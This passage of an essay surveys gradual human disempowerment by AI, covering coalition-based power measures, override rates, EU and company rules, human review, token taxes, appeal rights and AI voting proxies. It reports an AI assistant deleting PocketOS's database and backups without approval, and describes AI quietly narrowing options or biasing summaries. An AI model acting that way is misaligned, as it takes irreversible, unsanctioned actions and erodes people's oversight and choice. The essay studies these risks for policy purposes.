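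Moon and Boudreaux call the abolition of seats human disenfranchisement. Fewer people take part, but those who remain still decide everything. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. With two AI members, the three people can still win without them, but only if all three agree. With a third AI member, the AI systems can win alone and the people cannot. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same in both cases, so the change can be detected only by checking who belongs to them.

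In the third mechanism, agenda control, AI chooses the options. Suppose all five members are human, but software picks three building sites out of 40 for them to consider. The voting looks the same as before, yet no group of members can choose any of the other 37 sites. Anyone measuring the committee's power would have to count those sites too, but Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

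In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The same is true of a committee in which every member has a veto, because only the whole committee is then decisive. The number of coalitions therefore means little without a list of their members.

A larger difficulty is finding out how an institution really makes decisions. A minister who signs whatever the software drafts still makes the decisions on paper. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over.

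The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of an agency's AI recommendations are wrong and staff catch 80% of the errors, so they override 8% of recommendations. A few years later they override only 1.6%. The software may have improved, with 2% of its recommendations wrong and staff still catching 80% of the errors. Or 10% of its recommendations may still be wrong, with staff now catching only 16% of the errors. The agency could tell the difference by adding known errors to the queue, as airports add false images of weapons to X-ray screens to test their staff.

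*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a measure for a single person who takes advice from AI. In simplified form,

disempowerment = value she could reach alone − value she can expect with the AI.

Both values use the person's original goals. If a farmer could earn 50,000 a year on her own judgement and earns 60,000 with AI advice, the result is −10,000, so she has gained. If she comes to depend on the advice and it gets worse, she might earn 45,000, and the result is 5,000, so she has lost. The measure doesn't cover an adviser that changes what she wants, which the paper leaves to future work. It's also hard to apply, because nobody can observe how she would have done alone.

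Developers can test for some of this before they release a model. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an automated evaluation of whether AI assistants support human agency. But an assistant that encourages a clerk to think for herself won't help much if her employer gives her only ten seconds to decide each case.

These measures describe how much influence people have at a given time. Sienicki and Sienicki treat separately whether people could regain influence they have lost. Moon and Boudreaux recommend measuring this too, by checking whether an organisation still has the expertise and institutional knowledge to return decisions to people. The minister's country could have discovered its problem early if her officials had tried each year to pay one town's benefits by hand.

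### What current rules cover

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough that it could in principle include gradual disempowerment, since the definition covers large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This requirement excludes cases like Robodebt, and a slow loss of influence across thousands of offices would be hard to trace to any one model.

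The Code of Practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last two can be non-violent. But loss of control here concerns whether people can still direct, change or shut down a model. The minister's officials could still shut theirs down, though the consequences would be severe.

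The Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a welfare benefit or a job. These rules, most of which had not taken effect by late 2026, require that a person be able to oversee and override the system. They come closest to addressing non-violent failure, but they apply to one system at a time.

Company frameworks are narrower. OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's focuses on chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that several leading companies have included loss of control in their safety policies. Moon and Boudreaux object that existing evaluations test what a model can do and how safe and aligned it is, but not how it affects human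 decision-making. These evaluations also don't measure how widely a model is used, such as whether it runs one government department or forty.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, covers a wider range of risks, including systemic ones such as effects on the labour market and human autonomy. But it's a scientific assessment for governments, so it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

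Company leaders do say that people should stay in charge. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects Claims AI Should Replace Human Control* (Jolyen, 2026) reports a public argument about this between the heads of rival AI companies in November 2026. Amodei distinguished between automating particular tasks, such as driving or software development, and giving AI broader authority over society. The distinction is sensible, but it could miss a gradual failure like the one in the minister's country, where each agency had automated only particular tasks.

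### Human review and deliberate friction

Kulveit and colleagues propose three kinds of response, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*: estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence. They also call for research on where the tipping points are and which interventions work, both of which are still unknown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks highly of their paper, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible.

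The most direct way to limit AI's influence is to require a human decision. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. This would address disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement, but not agenda control, because AI could still write the list of options that people choose from.

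Human review also often fails in practice. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Those drivers had only one car to watch, while a reviewer may have hundreds of cases a day and may be blamed for the system's mistakes even when she had little chance to catch them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

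Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, argues that companies should stop trying to make every process effortless. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, she recommends "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at planned steps so that they pay attention to critical issues. She wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) with Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. According to *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, an article on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, the three propose that people state their reasons or assumptions before approving an agent's work, though not for every trivial step. Otherwise reviewers grow tired and come to rely on poor clues, such as fluent writing or the presence of sources.

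This idea has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that sells AI tools has a commercial reason to avoid those designs.

Friction is probably most useful for a few actions that are hard to undo. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy outlet, describes how an AI assistant deleted the main database and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds while trying to fix a login error it had run into. The company eventually got its data back, but nobody had to approve the deletion.

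*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways people oversee AI agents in a computational biology laboratory: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent. At PocketOS, an audit would have come too late, and a human monitor would have had almost no time to react. A compulsory pause before any deletion would have helped if the agent could not bypass it.

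Reviewing every case would be expensive. If an office handles 10,000 cases a day and each review takes six minutes, it needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random 5% takes six or seven. A sample that size would quickly reveal an error that affects a quarter of all cases, as Robodebt-style averaging might, but it would miss most errors that affect a single person.

The 125 reviewers are also the first staff a competitor would cut. As in the game with two firms, a review requirement works only if it binds every competitor. Such a requirement is hardest to arrange in war, when an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Reviewing only irreversible decisions puts the careful side at less of a disadvantage, which may make an agreement easier to reach.

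### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

Taxes address the economic part of the problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, start from a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to just under 10%.

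Irwin and colleagues want researchers to prioritise a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. If an AI company bills a customer $1 million for tokens and the rate is 10%, the government gets $100,000. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the token counts. If that failed, the government would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system from the inside.

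The tax's main advantage is that governments would collect it where people use the AI. A company couldn't avoid it by moving its profits to a low-tax country, and a poor country with no AI industry would still receive revenue, so it suits international competition better than an ordinary profits tax. But people can run some models on their own machines, where no cloud company measures their use, and Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also discuss the possibility that countries with powerful AI industries would veto the tax.

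One proposal is to tax only the final use of AI, so that the tax doesn't discourage businesses from investing. But a bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents might then pay nothing, because the agents' work would be an input to the bank's own services. Taxing that use too would give the bank a reason to keep some clerks, but it would also raise the price of everything made with AI.

A token tax may also raise too little money. In a hypothetical country where revenue from wage taxes falls by 100 billion and consumers spend 50 billion on AI, a 10% token tax would raise only 5 billion. Irwin and colleagues argue for research on the tax and have no evidence from one in operation. They acknowledge that economists still have to model who would bear it and how much useful activity it would prevent.

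Even a very successful token tax would replace lost revenue but not citizens' lost influence. A government that relied on it would resemble an oil state, because it would depend on people using AI rather than on people working. Irwin and colleagues think governments should pass such taxes early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

Wider ownership of capital gives people an income that doesn't depend on work. In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, the 50 without capital received 5% of all income once wages had fallen to a tenth of the total. If a public fund owned a fifth of the capital and split the income from it equally among all 100 people, those 50 would receive 14%. Somebody has to pay for the fund's shares, though, and they get more expensive the longer a government waits.

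Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, which shows that such payments can last. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could respond by voting for someone else, but citizens of a state that no longer needed them might have little power to restore the payment.

### The right to contest a decision

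A right to challenge automated decisions lets people correct an institution that has already wronged them. EU data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions made entirely by software, including the right to ask for human involvement and to contest the result. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", so people need a way to appeal as well as a clear explanation.

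In Robodebt, individual appeals succeeded without stopping the scheme, but a court case that challenged its method helped to end it. A right to contest decisions is therefore likely to work better if a successful appeal forces the agency to recheck similar cases. Rechecking makes each successful appeal more expensive for the agency, but it also gives the agency a reason to fix the rule before anyone appeals.

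In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) doubts that such rights would last. Appeals need lawyers, auditors and officials who understand the decision, and people may lose the skills these jobs require. In his simulation of a future with very advanced AI, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it.

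The dates come from Sahoo's assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. The reasoning behind them is fairly strong, because a right doesn't protect people if nobody knows how to use it. He recommends creating institutions with protected budgets for long-term problems, and requiring people to deliberate on the most important decisions so that they stay in practice. He accepts that this would waste resources. An extra ten years could also be valuable if people used the time to build such institutions.

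Competition puts less pressure on rights to contest decisions than on human review, at least in services for the public. The EU can require foreign lenders, like European ones, to hear appeals from European borrowers. It can't require this of lenders that serve only people elsewhere, so a European lender competing with them abroad may still have higher costs.

### AI that represents people

If institutions use AI that ordinary people can't follow, people could use AI of their own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes assistants that could make it easier to decide how to vote. Printed guides to ballot initiatives, which citizens vote on directly, can have several dense pages per question. With AI's help, voters might manage hundreds of questions and so control policy in much more detail.

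This could strengthen human influence, and it costs less than employing reviewers. But the same article acknowledges that it depends on many "ifs" about trust. Tech Policy Press' *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, Who Does It Serve?* warns that companies may design AI around their business models rather than the user's interests, as happened with social media. Public funding or a legal duty of loyalty might help, though the duty would be hard to enforce if the bias lay in which arguments the assistant mentioned first.

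In the RAND model's terms, an assistant that votes for its owner is a form of AI enfranchisement, and one that summarises 300 ballot questions has considerable agenda control. If millions of voters used copies of the same model, a small bias in its summaries could affect every question on the ballot, while the official count would still show that only people had voted. Sharma and colleagues found that users often liked the conversations that put their judgement at risk, which suggests that voters' satisfaction would be a poor test of whether their assistants represented them.
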